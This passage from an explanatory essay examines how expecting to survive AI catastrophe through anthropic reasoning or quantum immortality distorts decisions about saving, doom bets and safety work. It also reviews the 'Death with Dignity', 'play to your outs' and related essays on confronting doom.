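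Suppose AI shares would multiply an investment by ten in a lucky world and by two in a world that was never in danger, while bonds would triple it in both. With the numbers from the π problem, 93.4% of survivors were never in danger. The average return on the shares among all survivors is then

0.934 × 2 + 0.066 × 10 ≈ 2.5

so the saver should buy bonds. A path-based immortalist gives the lucky world a 90% chance and expects

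0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.2

so they should buy the shares. Both are planning only for worlds in which they survive, and they still reach opposite conclusions.

What is worth saving also depends on the kind of world a person survives in. The Microsoft example works only if the stock market happens to survive along with the investor. Turchin's lonely survivor would need food, and the shares would be worthless. A saver who wants to leave money to somebody, or to spend it before any disaster, also has to consider the branches in which they die.

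Miller and Turchin apply similar reasoning to reputation. They imagine someone who will publicly support the pessimists only if it will make that person look wise later. If humanity survives through amazing luck, future generations may admire those who warned of the danger. If there was never much danger, they will think the same people foolish. On the figures above, a survivor has a 93.4% chance of being in the second situation, so the status-seeker should keep quiet according to ordinary probability, but speak up according to the path-based answer.

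But future generations may not be able to tell these cases apart. A war that happened to delay AI until somebody solved alignment might look like an ordinary war rather than proof that humanity had escaped extinction. It would also be unfair to call someone foolish for having said extinction was 90% likely just because humanity survived. And someone who cares about the truth, or about reducing the danger, has reasons to speak regardless of how survivors will remember them.

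### Betting on the end of the world

An ordinary bet on doom can't reward someone for being right, because nobody would be left to pay or collect. A share that pays a dollar after everyone has died is worthless even to someone certain that this will happen. The loan proposed in Embee's thread avoids this problem because the pessimist gets the money up front.

Suppose a pessimist gives humanity a 10% chance of surviving the next ten years and an optimist gives it 90%. If we ignore ordinary interest, both should welcome a loan from the optimist to the pessimist with any repayment between 1.11 and 10 times the sum lent. For example, the optimist might lend $1,000 now in return for $3,000 in ten years. The expected repayment is $2,700 by the optimist's estimate and $300 by the pessimist's.

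A borrower who treated their own survival as certain could not make this deal. They should refuse to repay more than the $1,000 they borrowed, but the optimist needs at least $1,111 to break even.

The loan is an imperfect test of which belief governs a person's decisions. The borrower gains only if they spend the money before the disaster, and someone with plenty of savings may have no use for another thousand dollars. The lender has to trust the borrower to be solvent after ten years of expecting the world to end. Neither of them can count on courts or banks if humanity survives in ruins.

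The lenders would also win every such bet on record, even if the pessimists' estimate of the danger was exactly right. If people survive in ten of a hundred branches of equal measure, the lenders collect in those ten, and nobody is left in the other ninety to settle the bets. Survival is still some evidence that the danger was smaller than the pessimists thought, as it is in the π problem. But the lenders' perfect record adds nothing to that evidence, because bets are settled only in branches where the lenders win.

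### Dying with dignity

Conditioning on survival is reasonable when planning a pension, but it is a mistake when deciding whether to help prevent a catastrophe. Work that raises humanity's chance of survival from 10% to 11% looks useless to someone who has already assumed that they will live, because that assumption ignores the risk the work would reduce.

Yudkowsky attacked a similar habit in "Death with Dignity", published on April Fools' Day 2022. He wrote that humanity wasn't going to solve alignment, and that people should aim to help it die with slightly more dignity. He measured dignity by humanity's log odds of survival, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of surviving to the chance of not surviving. Doubling the odds always adds one bit. Moving from odds of 1:1,000 to 2:1,000 adds only about a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of survival, but it earns as much dignity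 as moving from even odds to 2:1.

*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* presents a goal measured in small improvements as a remedy for people's tendency to do nothing when they think no option has a decent chance of success, instead of doing whatever has the best chance. They may give up research and lie in bed, or spend a large salary on short-term pleasures. Changing this tendency would be ideal but is very hard, whereas small improvements are something people can achieve.

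The essay also warns against planning around a comfortable improbability. For example, someone has a scheme that will almost certainly fail, but argues that everyone will die if it does, so they may as well assume it will work. Yudkowsky objected that people who reason like this rarely stop at one assumption, and assume away other unpleasant facts as they meet them. Someone who makes five independent assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, is planning for a world with a probability of about 1 in 3,000.

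He thought that if humanity survived, it would be because some unexpected good news arrived and people who had kept facing reality were ready to use it. The good news would probably not be the miracle that anyone had chosen to count on. He also expected desperate schemes to do harm, since they take resources from better efforts and their inventors tend to dismiss objections by saying that everyone is doomed otherwise.

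Anthropic survival can become this kind of assumption. Suppose someone thinks AI has a 90% chance of killing everyone, but is certain they will live and plans only for that. Their plan ignores futures to which they gave a 90% chance. If they also guess what the surviving world must contain, such as a war over Taiwan or an easy solution to alignment, they ignore even more. The danger is greatest when the plan depends on the guess, as it would for someone who stopped working on safety because they expected a war to delay AI.

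### Playing to your outs

Ladish accepted the strategy in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* but found the slogan depressing. To most people, dying with dignity suggests a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting. He preferred "play to your outs", a phrase from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is badly behind should work out which cards could still win them the game, called their outs, and play so that they will win if one turns up, rather than try to lose by less.

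Ladish knew that this might encourage people to plan around unlikely outcomes they found comforting. He answered that a player needs real outs, and that someone without any should look for some rather than settle for the plan that seems closest to working. That could mean searching for new alignment methods, finding exceptionally talented researchers, or working on policies that would slow the race between developers.

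He also thought it legitimate to work on one necessary part of a plan while doubting that the other parts would be ready in time. Suppose survival requires both a technical method and an agreement to use it. A researcher can recognise that developing the method matters most if others secure the agreement, without assuming that they probably will. Ladish added that playing to one's outs does not justify crazy or violent plans, most of which are stupid and unlikely to work.

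An out is something that a player can prepare for and that would improve the result. Quantum immortality doesn't meet this standard, because it would keep the person alive whatever happened and doesn't help them decide what to prepare for. Thinking about the surviving branches is useful only if people ask what led to survival there and whether anyone here could make it more likely.

### Other ways of facing doom

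In 2025 the LessWrong writer Ruby reviewed these essays and several others in *A collection of approaches to confronting doom, and my thoughts on them*. Ruby liked the idea of dignity but suspected that Ladish's version would more easily lead to fantasy. It might push people towards complete plans for victory instead of more realistic partial improvements, such as a better understanding of what happens inside AI systems. A reviewer who plays Magic described a player who needs a 10% event followed by a 30% event, which leaves a 3% chance of winning. Ruby also doubted that many people could stay motivated by a goal they thought so unlikely. Their real motivation might be to play as well as possible, which is much the same as dignity.

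The LessWrong writer TurnTrout rejected dignity as a goal for a different reason. He imagined his mother trapped in a vault, and said that searching for dignified plans is not the same as searching for plans that would get her out. Ruby thought the two searches would differ only for someone who was bad at making dignified plans, and found the defiance in TurnTrout's essay close to denial. When Ruby's wife had cancer, from which she recovered, Ruby did many things to avoid thinking later, if she died, of something else that might have helped.

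Other writers in the collection are less concerned with strategy. A writer called Sarah describes moving between the fast world she works in, where AI may soon change everything, and the slow world she lives in, where it is fine to waste a day. C. S. Lewis wrote that if an atomic bomb was coming, people should be working, teaching, listening to music and bathing their children when it came. Ruby admired that passage but complained that Lewis treated the bomb as something nobody could influence, whereas people in democracies can at least lobby their governments about AI.

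Ruby also used an AI research tool to find what people elsewhere have said about grief and expecting to die, but learned little new. Ruby guessed this was because the dominant religions all speak of an afterlife, which makes death much less bad. In the comments, Turchin suggested that people could also face doom by expecting to survive it through quantum immortality, but added that this makes a person more likely to observe an s-risk.
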